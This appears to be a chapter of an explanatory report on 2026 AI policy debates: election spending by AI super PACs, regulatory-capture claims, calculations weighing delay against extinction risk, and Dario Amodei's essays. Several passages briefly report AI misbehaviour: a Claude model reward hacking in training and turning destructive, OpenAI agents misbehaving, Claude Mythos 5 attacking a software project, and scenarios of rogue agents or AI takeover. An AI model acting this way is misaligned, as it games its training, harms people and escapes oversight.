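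### Money in the 2026 elections

Andreessen's allies have committed large sums to this programme. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*, reported that a new group, Leading the Future, had raised $100 million by August 2025. It runs super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes its aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

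According to Gage's *The AI factions* (2026), Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. On the other side, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want binding rules for the leading AI companies. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the total from AI companies, executives and investors on both sides at more than $180 million.

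The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state bill to regulate AI and was running for Congress. Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), examined campaign finance records. According to a summary of his findings in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. Bores lost in June, though he said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Leading the Future then held back, spending only $7.4 million on the general election by late October.

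By Gage's count, the network entered three competitive races in November and lost all of them. One was the South Carolina Senate race, which Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, identifies as the network's largest bet. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, looked at cryptocurrency and AI PACs together and found that the side they backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the following morning.

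| Group | Recorded spending on candidates | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and its allies, against state rules | $27.9 million | Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First and others, for stricter rules | $44.4 million | Public First's Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |

The spending figures come from Gage, and the first may well be too low. Sledge found that Leading the Future had moved more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Win rates are misleading too. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that the cryptocurrency PACs, whose methods the AI industry has copied, spread small sums among candidates certain to win and then advertise their own win rates.

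The election results are weaker evidence about AI than either side suggests. Democrats took more than forty House seats from Republicans, and the three losing candidates backed by Leading the Future were Republicans. Most of the Republicans Public First supported also lost. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, which is a clearer sign of public feeling, although many of them were probably thinking of electricity bills and water. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

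### Do safety rules protect large companies?

Accelerationists often say that the big AI companies secretly want regulation because it would keep out competitors. Andreessen lists "regulatory capture" among the enemies in his manifesto, and in *Why AI Will Save the World* he used an old story about Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban because they believed alcohol was harmful, and bootleggers because it let them sell illegal drink at high prices. He casts sincere safety campaigners as the Baptists and AI company heads who ask for rules as the bootleggers.

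This does happen in other industries. A $5 million safety audit is a negligible expense for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but it would take half the revenue of a company with $10 million. Anthropic is now very large and pays for much of the campaign for stricter rules, so it is reasonable to ask what it would gain.

But lawmakers can avoid much of the problem by exempting small companies. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI, as passed, placed its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such rules burden the leading companies but not most start-ups.

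The donations don't fit the theory very well either. If safety rules mainly protected the biggest companies, OpenAI's president would have little reason to give millions to a network that opposes them. Andreessen's firm owns shares in OpenAI and in many smaller companies that would like to avoid regulation. The large AI companies disagree about which rules would be good for business, and their money has gone to both sides.

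## Counting the cost of delay against the risk of extinction

Andreessen's claim that slowing AI leads to deaths leaves out the lives that a delay might save by making a catastrophe less likely. People on both sides have compared the lives lost with the lives saved, and they reach opposite answers depending largely on whether they count only people alive today or also everyone who might live in the future.

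### Counting everyone who might ever live

The best-known case for counting future people is Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which begins with a point that an accelerationist would welcome. An advanced civilisation could settle other stars, so every moment of delay wastes energy that could have supported people. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has 10¹³ stars. If each supported ten billion people, the region would hold 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could simulate human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

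Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying. If people could use the stars for a billion years, starting ten million years late would lose 1 percent of the total value. A 1 percent chance of extinction loses the same amount on average, because it is a 1 percent chance of losing everything. Since galaxies last for billions of years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same reasoning, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom advised anyone who wants to maximize the total well-being of all possible people to "minimize existential risk" and not to worry about speed.

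This conclusion is a little too simple, because a delay also leaves humanity exposed to dangers that good AI might remove, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed those dangers against the risk from AI and was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. For example, if other threats had a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity each year, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by almost 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is still a small cut but far more than a ten-millionth of a point.

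### Counting only people now alive

Many people do not think that failing to create a happy person harms anyone. On this view, called a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because of what it does to people who exist, not because it prevents others from being born. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that this view changes the answer. Someone who holds it and thinks technology might soon end ageing has to weigh the risk that people will die in a catastrophe against the risk that they will die of old age while they wait.

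A short formula shows where the balance lies. Suppose that AI will kill everyone with probability p if nobody delays it, and that if it goes well it will put an end to ordinary death. Let m be the share of people who die each year, T the length of the delay in years, and d the amount by which the delay cuts the risk. Without a delay, a person's chance of survival is 1 − p. With a delay, the person has to live through the wait, which has a probability of about 1 − mT, and then survive the arrival of AI, which has a probability of 1 − p + d. Delay pays if

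(1 − mT) × (1 − p + d) > 1 − p

For short delays, this is roughly the same as

d > (1 − p) × m × T

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75 percent of the world's population. If the risk is 20 percent and the delay is one year, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.0075 × 1 = 0.006, so the delay has to cut the risk by at least 0.6 percentage points, from 20 percent to 19.4.

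Counting lives gives the same result. During the year of delay, 62 million people would die, but there was a 20 percent chance that AI would have killed them anyway, so the average loss from the delay is about 50 million lives. Cutting the risk to 8.2 billion people by 0.6 percentage points also saves about 50 million lives on average.

| Risk without delay | Length of delay | Cut needed, in percentage points | Cut as a share of the whole risk |
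|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 year | 0.08 | 0.1% |
| 20% | 1 year | 0.6 | 3% |
| 5% | 1 year | 0.7 | 14% |
| 1% | 1 year | 0.74 | 74% |
| 20% | 10 years | 6 | 30% |
| 5% | 10 years | 7 | Impossible |

Someone who agrees with MIRI that extinction is more than 90 percent likely should accept a year's delay for almost any improvement in safety. Someone who puts the risk below 0.75 percent should reject the delay even if it would make AI perfectly safe, because on average more people would die during the wait than the added safety would save. So two people who count only the living can reach opposite conclusions about a pause because they disagree about the danger.

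### Bostrom's paper on timing

In February 2026 Bostrom published his own calculation for people now alive, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which surprised readers who knew him as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive will die within a few decades if nothing changes. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

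He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they would have about 1,400. If p is the risk that launching causes extinction, launching now raises average life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

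The 97 percent figure matters little in practice, despite the attention it attracted, because hardly anyone is choosing between building superintelligence now and never building it. Even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want it built eventually. Bostrom's more useful results are about how long to wait when research is making AI safer.

| How much the risk falls each year | Best wait if the risk is now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
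|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 1% of its size | None | None | None | 14 years |
| By 10% of its size | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| By 50% of its size | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The longest waits are justified when research moves at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and the work is soon done if it is very fast. These results support accelerationists less than the paper's reputation suggests. Anyone who puts the risk at 50 percent and expects it to fall by a tenth each year should wait nine years, even if they give no weight to future generations.

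Some of the waits are also too short because the model simplifies death rates. To give people an average of 40 more years, Bostrom assumes that everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, whatever their age. That rate, 2.5 percent, is more than three times the true one. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will probably live for decades, so far fewer of them would die during a short delay than he assumes. With a death rate of 0.75 percent, his equations give a wait of about eleven years instead of the eight months in the table. The correct figure is slightly lower, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

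Bostrom tries many variations. If people care 3 percent less about each year than the one before, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. If life after AI would also be twice as good, the wait disappears. He points out that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from speed and less to lose, so giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch.

In his more detailed model, the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Researchers can learn more from a finished system than from its weaker predecessors, so he expects safety to improve fastest just after AGI becomes possible. He would therefore move quickly until then and pause for a few months or years before deploying the system widely, or for less time if it did well in tests. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The plan depends on companies being willing to stop just when their product has become most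 valuable, and on the finished system being safe enough to study.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, where Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied that a count of healthy years leaves out things ordinary people want, such as for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting, but concern for ageing parents favours speed. He said the person-affecting view might be one part of a more plausible position, but did not claim that it was correct.

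Kulveit's objection is a good one even for someone who gives no weight to people who don't exist yet. Billions of people now alive want humanity to continue after them, and a calculation on their behalf should include that wish. The strength of that wish is harder to judge. One commenter said that people's behaviour shows little interest in the distant future, and cited a survey whose participants, when asked without prompting, did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

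A little concern for future generations makes a large difference to the best launch date. Another reader reprogrammed Bostrom's model and assumed that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the case where the best wait had been eight months, it grew to eleven years. People would still expect to live for about 1,000 years on average, compared with 1,120 if they thought only of themselves.

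Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. If a medieval alchemist had a potion with a 10 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 90 percent chance of killing them all, people who expected to live another 30 years would gain from drinking it, because their expected remaining life would rise to 140 years. Almost everyone now alive would be glad they hadn't drunk it. This is a strong reason to give unborn people some weight, though it doesn't prove that they should count as much as the living.

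The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, and Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He doubts they would, and thinks most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom argues in a reply to Kulveit that a patient who makes the final decision can still use an analysis of the trade-offs. This is fair, but a few companies and governments are making the decision about AI for everybody else.

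Bostrom says that his paper does not support any particular policy, but Kulveit expects people to quote the surgery comparison without the qualifications. Haggstrom objects to the passage in which Bostrom considers only existing people and leaves future generations for later work. He calls it a "deniability clause" because it would let Bostrom disown the paper's conclusions if anyone called them reckless.

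### How much risk is wealth worth?

Accelerationists also expect AI to make people much richer. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has calculated how much extinction risk people should accept in return. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, about five times the usual US rate, and that each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of extinction.

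Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption, based on what Americans will pay to avoid danger. A 1 percent risk a year is therefore equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent that AI adds. But as people get richer, they value life more relative to extra consumption. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the risk cancels out the benefit of growth, and people should stop. If the risk were 2 percent a year, they should never start, because it would be equivalent to losing 12 percent of consumption from the beginning.

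How soon they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a number called γ (gamma).

- If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction.
- If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. They should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and the total risk has reached 4 percent.
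- If γ is 3, each doubling adds a quarter as much as the one before. They should stop after less than two and a half years, with a total risk of 2 percent.

In a second version of the model, people face the whole risk at once and choose between using AI and never using it. The table gives the highest risk they should accept. "Unlimited wealth" means that AI makes consumption infinite immediately, and "longer lives" means that it also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

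| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much better off it can make anyone. Jones finds the results for γ of 1 or less unappealing, since they allow people to risk extinction for infinite wealth, and much of the economics literature uses higher values. Extra years of life, by contrast, don't lose value the way a second car does, and a person can compare them directly with the risk of death. So if Jones is right, the promise of cheap goods does little to justify risking extinction, and the prospect of medical advances gives accelerationists a much better argument.

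Jones also found that caring more about future generations can make people accept more risk. When he gave later years more weight, the highest acceptable risk in the case of unlimited wealth and longer lives rose above 90 percent. The apparent conflict with *Astronomical Waste* arises because the two papers compare different things. In Jones's model, people who refuse AI never get it, so all later generations have shorter lives, whereas Bostrom was writing about a delay, after which later generations would still get the benefits. Jones says it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling before doing a calculation like his.

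### If AI replaced humanity

Accelerationists who count only people alive today still have to answer those who also count future generations. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, attempted this in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026. Barnett (2026) argues that Bostrom's reasoning from 2003 applies to an asteroid but not to AI. An asteroid could leave the planet lifeless, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive, build a civilisation and perhaps spread to other stars. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", which would be a disaster for eight billion people but would still leave intelligent life from Earth with a future.

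Barnett concludes that people should weigh the eight billion lives at risk against the lives that AI could save. He would accept a year's delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Both judgments are consistent with the formula for people now alive. If the risk is 20 percent, a one-year delay must cut it by 0.6 points to be worthwhile, and a ten-year delay by 6 points. Barnett exaggerates the death toll of the longer delay when he puts it at nearly a billion. At present rates about 620 million people would die, and AI might not have saved all of them.

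Barnett's reading of *Astronomical Waste* omits Bostrom's concern about outcomes that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. If machines filled the galaxy but felt nothing, or cared about nothing worthwhile, that potential would be lost even though intelligence had survived. So Barnett's argument works only if an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as a human one. He thinks it is confused to assume that only biological minds can have moral value. He may be right, but even if machines could be conscious, the ones that replaced humanity might not be, or might not have good lives.

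In a reply to Barnett, David Denkenberger made the related point that if the future is as large as Bostrom thinks, a tiny difference in value between a human future and an AI one would outweigh the deaths of eight billion people. The two futures would have to be equal in value to within less than one part in a billion for the difference not to matter. Barnett answered that preventing an AI takeover today might only postpone it, extending human control for a very short time by astronomical standards. Denkenberger agreed that people will probably lose control eventually, but said that even a very small chance of keeping it for good would be enough for his argument.

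Denkenberger is right about the arithmetic, but his point supports caution only for people who expect a human future to be better than one after an AI takeover. He acknowledges that some people expect the opposite, and the same enormous numbers would give them a reason to welcome the takeover.

Toby Tremlett raised a more practical problem with the asteroid comparison. Someone might use AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before machines could run power stations by themselves. Then there would be no successors, and Bostrom's original argument would apply in full.

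### Does delay make AI safer?

All these calculations depend on how much a delay would improve safety, and nobody has measured that. Barnett thinks the improvement would be very small. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and that a pause would interrupt this process. He also thinks extinction is very unlikely, and wrote that there was no evidence that current models' apparent good behaviour was an elaborate deception.

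The history supports Barnett for technologies whose failures people can survive. MIRI argues that superintelligence would not be one of them. The events of July 2026, six months after Barnett's post, fit both accounts to some extent. OpenAI's agents behaved badly in a way nobody had intended, which weakens his claim about current models, but people found out because the agents were in use. Anthropic's experiments with teaching models the reasons for good conduct also suggest that laboratory research can improve the behavior of AI models, at least those too weak to be a serious threat.

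A commenter called titotal pointed out that if societies learn to handle a technology by living with it, as Barnett argues, they will find that harder when the technology changes very quickly. Barnett's argument is therefore a good reason not to stop AI altogether, but a much weaker reason to speed it up.

A pause could also make things worse, in which case d would be negative and no delay would pay. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen:

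- Development might move to secret or military projects, or to countries that care less about safety.
- Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that progress afterwards was sudden and harder to control.
- A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to accept another.
- A temporary ban might become permanent.

He thinks a leading developer would avoid most of these problems if it used up its lead to take extra precautions, because the pause would end when a rival caught up. For the same reason, the pause would probably last only a few months. An international ban could last much longer but would need the inspections and powers that make people uneasy about MIRI's treaty.

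If the risk is 20 percent, a year's delay needs to reduce it by only a thirtieth to be worthwhile for people now alive. It seems reasonable to hope that a well-run pause late in development, with researchers working on the most advanced systems, would achieve that. A ten-year pause would need to cut the risk by almost a third, and it is much harder to believe that it would stay well run for long enough to do so.

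Barnett asks whether some other measure could reduce the risk without losing so many lives, and spending more on safety research is an obvious candidate. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, found that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the danger would be justified in most of the cases he considered, even if future generations counted for nothing. For the United States, 1 percent is roughly $300 billion a year. An accelerationist could support this without asking anyone to slow down, although some research takes time no matter how much is spent on it.

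Models of pausing are also easy to get wrong. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended Jones's work to find out when a pause would be worthwhile. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and in the corrected version pausing was worthwhile in some cases.

### Would AI end death?

The figure of 0.6 percentage points assumes that good AI would prevent every ordinary death from the day it arrived. Charlie Guthmann replied to Barnett that new drugs take many years to develop and test, and that a lack of ideas is not the main reason. Researchers worked on the drugs behind today's weight-loss injections for about half a century. If AI became capable enough in 2030, Guthmann would not expect much effect on the medicines people take until the early 2040s. Barnett himself made a similar point, saying that no amount of medical research in 1925 could have produced MRI scanners, because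 other industries, such as large-scale liquid helium production, had to come first.

The lag between advanced AI and the cures it produces matters less than it seems to. If cures arrive twelve years after advanced AI, whenever it is built, postponing AI by a year still postpones the cures by a year. The lag mainly affects people who will die within those twelve years. They gain nothing from faster AI development and could still die in a catastrophe, so they have reason to prefer caution.

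The number of years AI would add to people's lives matters far more. Suppose that AI cured many diseases but added only 20 years to the average life. If the risk of extinction is 20 percent, a year's delay would make each person lose 0.8 × 0.0075 × 20 years on average, or about six weeks of life. But if AI is going to kill everyone, the delay also gives them all one more year, and a 20 percent chance of an extra year is worth about ten weeks. That benefit is too small to matter when AI ends death altogether, but here it is larger than the loss, so a short delay would be worthwhile even if it made AI no safer.

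The case for speed therefore depends on people living very much longer. Bostrom calls his figure of 1,400 years conservative because it leaves out possibilities such as copying people's minds into computers. But no treatment has yet stopped people from ageing, so the figure is a guess about what superintelligence could do. Someone who expects only ordinary medical progress should be much more willing to wait.

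### Can anyone predict the distant future?

Barnett's broadest objection to *Astronomical Waste* is that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years. Economists with plenty of data still disagree about what a housing law will do over twenty years. He therefore thinks people should judge AI policy by its effects in the coming decades, as they would any other policy.

He is right about most decisions, because their effects become impossible to trace after a few generations. Extinction is an exception. Nobody can predict what people will be doing in a million years, but if humanity dies out this century, we can safely predict that there will be no people then. An AI takeover falls somewhere between the two. Its effects could also last a very long time, but it is much harder to know whether they would be good or bad.

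Guthmann added that people who say they don't know what harms AI will cause cannot then treat its benefits as guaranteed. Barnett could reply that a cure for cancer ten years from now is easier to foresee than the state of the galaxy. But his case for speed also depends on the chance that AI will kill people alive today, which is a forecast about the next few decades.

Someone can also count future people without letting them outweigh everything else. If they value all future generations together as much as the eight billion people alive today, extinction is twice as bad, while the deaths during a delay stay the same. The cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay therefore falls by half, from 0.6 percentage points to 0.3. If they give future generations nine times the weight of the present one, the cut needed is only 0.06 points. Both calculations rest on the assumption, which William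 MacAskill rejects, that every future in which humanity survives is equally good.

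## Dario Amodei's case for building what he warns about

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, whose Claude models are among the most capable in the world, so he is one of the few people in this dispute who can act on his own views. He thinks such systems could end most disease within a decade but could also destroy civilisation. Catastrophists accuse him of speeding up the race he warns about, and accelerationists accuse him of exaggerating the danger to get rules that hurt his rivals. He has set out his position in a series of long essays. In January 2026 he still thought it was impossible to slow AI down much, but by September he was asking companies to slow it down.

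### A century of medicine in ten years

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes what could happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives, if all goes well. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

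What these geniuses achieved would depend on what Amodei calls the marginal returns to intelligence, or how much a task benefits from more thinking. An air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots, and a million brilliant biologists would still have to wait for cells to grow. He therefore doubts that AI would transform the world in days, but he also rejects the view that these limits would keep it from contributing much.

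Amodei bases his argument about medicine on the claim that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. He says small numbers of very able people make them, often long after they first became possible. Biologists knew about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR in the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He concludes that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. The CRISPR example is persuasive but relies partly on hindsight, because biologists in 1990 had thousands of other curiosities to pursue and could not know which one mattered.

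Amodei makes a good case that drug trials need not hold everything up. Trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. Covid vaccines worked well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

Amodei predicts that AI will make it possible to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95 percent or more, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150. He is less confident about poverty, because economies also depend on institutions, which may be weak or corrupt. He guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach the poorest countries within the period. In his "dream scenario", developing economies grow by 20 percent a year, which he says would raise sub-Saharan Africa's income per head to China's present level in five to ten years. Five years would be too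 short, because at that rate an income of $2,000 would reach only about $5,000. After ten years it would reach about $12,400, which is close to China's level. Population growth would lower both figures.

Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, since the technology is also useful for propaganda and surveillance. He wants a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and share the benefits with countries that support it.

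He expects people to remain useful at work for a while by doing whatever AI does least well. Eventually, he thinks, AI will be so good and so cheap that the present economy will no longer make sense. He mentions a universal basic income and several stranger possibilities, but says nobody has yet worked out a good answer. He worries less about meaning, which he thinks comes mostly from relationships. He declines to predict when powerful AI will arrive, and leaves out mind uploading because it would probably come more than ten years later.

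### Five dangers

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei imagines 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world around 2027 and asks what a national security adviser should worry about.

| Danger | What could happen | What Amodei proposes |
|---|---|---|
| AI acting on its own | Systems develop destructive aims and overpower humanity | Train a stable character, study the networks from the inside, publish failures, require openness by law |
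| Misuse for destruction | An amateur makes a biological weapon with AI's help | Filters on models, screening of DNA orders, better vaccines |
| Misuse to seize power | A government or company rules through drones, surveillance and propaganda | No advanced chips for China, strict limits on democratic governments, scrutiny of AI companies |
| Economic disruption | Half of entry-level office jobs go within one to five years, and wealth collects in a few hands | Better data, help for employees, progressive taxes |
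| Indirect effects | People become addicted to AI or lose their sense of purpose | Trustworthy AI that helps people foresee such problems |

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, found the essay's remedies more valuable than its warnings. One of those warnings is about biological weapons. Anyone able to make a plague today probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while most people who would like to kill at random lack the skill. A model that guided an amateur through every step would remove this protection. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already double or triple the chance of success in some relevant areas.

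Amodei agrees with MIRI that companies grow AI systems more than they build them, but he thinks MIRI's argument about the danger of AI acting alone wrongly assumes a system that pursues one goal ruthlessly. Anthropic's researchers find that models are messier than that and have absorbed many humanlike characters from human writing. In one experiment, they told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where it could. Amodei says it cheated, decided it must be a "bad person" and began to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by telling it that cheating on those tasks was allowed.

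This experiment gives some support to both sides. The fault was unlike the one MIRI's theory predicts, and it was easy to fix. But it was also hard to foresee, and Amodei expects training to produce many more like it, some of which people may notice only when it is too late. He thought Anthropic could realistically train Claude during 2026 to follow its constitution, a document that sets out its values, almost without fail. Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project in July makes it hard to believe that the company has succeeded.

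Amodei calls humanity's odds "good", though in September 2025 he had put the chance that things would go very badly at 25 percent, which might include disasters short of extinction. That level of risk is acceptable for a risky business but too high for a civilisation.

### Why take part?

Amodei's reasons for building AI anyway form an argument with three premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does.
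2. The world is safer if careful developers are in the lead.
3. A leading company can influence research, industry practice and law much more than one that stays out.

To support the first premise, he points out that the recipe for powerful AI is simple and the prize is worth trillions of dollars a year. If one company stopped, others would build it "nearly as fast", and if all the companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. The third premise underlies what he calls a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its rivals have to compete on safety.

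There is some evidence of such influence. Other companies have adopted parts of Anthropic's method of training models on written principles, and some have added filters meant to block help with biological weapons. California and New York have passed transparency laws that Anthropic supported. But Amodei complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even Anthropic's modest proposals. He also fears that companies will drop their filters to save money, as the filters make up nearly 5 percent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models.

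The first two premises are also in tension. If rivals are only a few months behind, a careful leader can spend only a few months on extra precautions before a less careful one catches up. If the lead is longer, the claim that others would have built the same thing nearly as fast is weaker. Amodei wants to lengthen the democracies' lead by denying China chips, and to bind Western companies with common rules. The plan is reasonable, but it makes the case for building AI depend on laws that mostly do not exist yet.

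The argument also requires Anthropic's good influence to outweigh the pressure it puts on its rivals. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 25 percent without Anthropic. If the company has an even chance of being ahead at the critical moment, and its being ahead would cut the risk by 5 percentage points, the average benefit is 2.5 points. If its presence also makes everyone hurry, adding 3 points, Anthropic has raised the overall risk to 25.5 percent.

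### The charge of feeding the race

Catastrophists think hurrying does great harm, because each company founded as a safer alternative has become another rival for the others to beat. MIRI would add that being careful helps little when nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Some insiders agree. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

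Some people worried about extinction have been less hostile. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz said the January essay was good in many respects and slightly raised his opinion of Anthropic. Quartz more sardonically described the warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital".

Amodei replies that staying out would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. In January he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", though he allowed that stronger evidence of danger might one day justify much stronger action. Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improvement so that work on the risks could keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, which fits METR's later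 estimate for Anthropic's own models. He also warned that swarms of rogue AI agents might seize control of the internet within six months, as CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reported.

This change weakens his first premise. If companies can slow down together, it is no longer obvious that the others would carry on without Anthropic. The Straits Times reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI supported a voluntary slowdown, and the people who asked for a pause in 2023 could fairly say that both men were three years late. But Amodei says progress "will still seem fast", so he is far from wanting the halt that MIRI demands. Olson (2026) titled her piece *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*. A slowdown by American companies also doesn't remove his worry about China, unless they are far enough ahead to slow down and keep their lead.

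Amodei's medical forecast suggests that a slowdown would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk of catastrophe only slightly. Suppose AI has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise adds 75 years to the average life. With a year's delay, each person now alive would lose about 23 weeks of life on average but gain ten from the postponement of any catastrophe, for a net loss of about 13 weeks. For someone with 40 ordinary years left, each percentage point off the risk adds about 60 weeks of life expectancy. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 20 percent to about 19.8 percent.

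### Are the warnings good for business?

Accelerationists object that Anthropic profits from fear. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused the company of using fear-mongering to capture regulators. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture. He replies that he wants the lightest rules that would work, starting with a duty to disclose risks, and that the laws Anthropic helped shape exempt smaller companies. He adds that Anthropic has criticised government policy even though many people warned him that this could bring unfavourable treatment.

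The exemptions are a good answer to the complaint about start-ups, but they do less to show that Anthropic gains nothing. Disclosure laws add little to its work, because it already publishes long reports on its models. The ban on chip sales to China, which Amodei thinks may be the most important single measure, would hold back Anthropic's competitors there. A general slowdown would also benefit whichever company was ahead when it began.

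But Amodei was writing about the dangers of AI before he had a company to protect. He co-wrote a well-known paper on accidents in AI systems in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded. A warning can also be both profitable and true, so accelerationists still have to show that the danger is small.

### Should people hand over control?

In November 2026 Amodei faced a different accusation, that he and his colleagues wanted people to give up control voluntarily. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to Mills, they reason that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. People who hold this view cite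 self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers.

Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In February he told *The New York Times* that people would want AI to make the decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead scientific research and give orders to humans. An old slide that came out in litigation described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". But Amodei also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

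Rival executives had been arguing the opposite without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said earlier in the month, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

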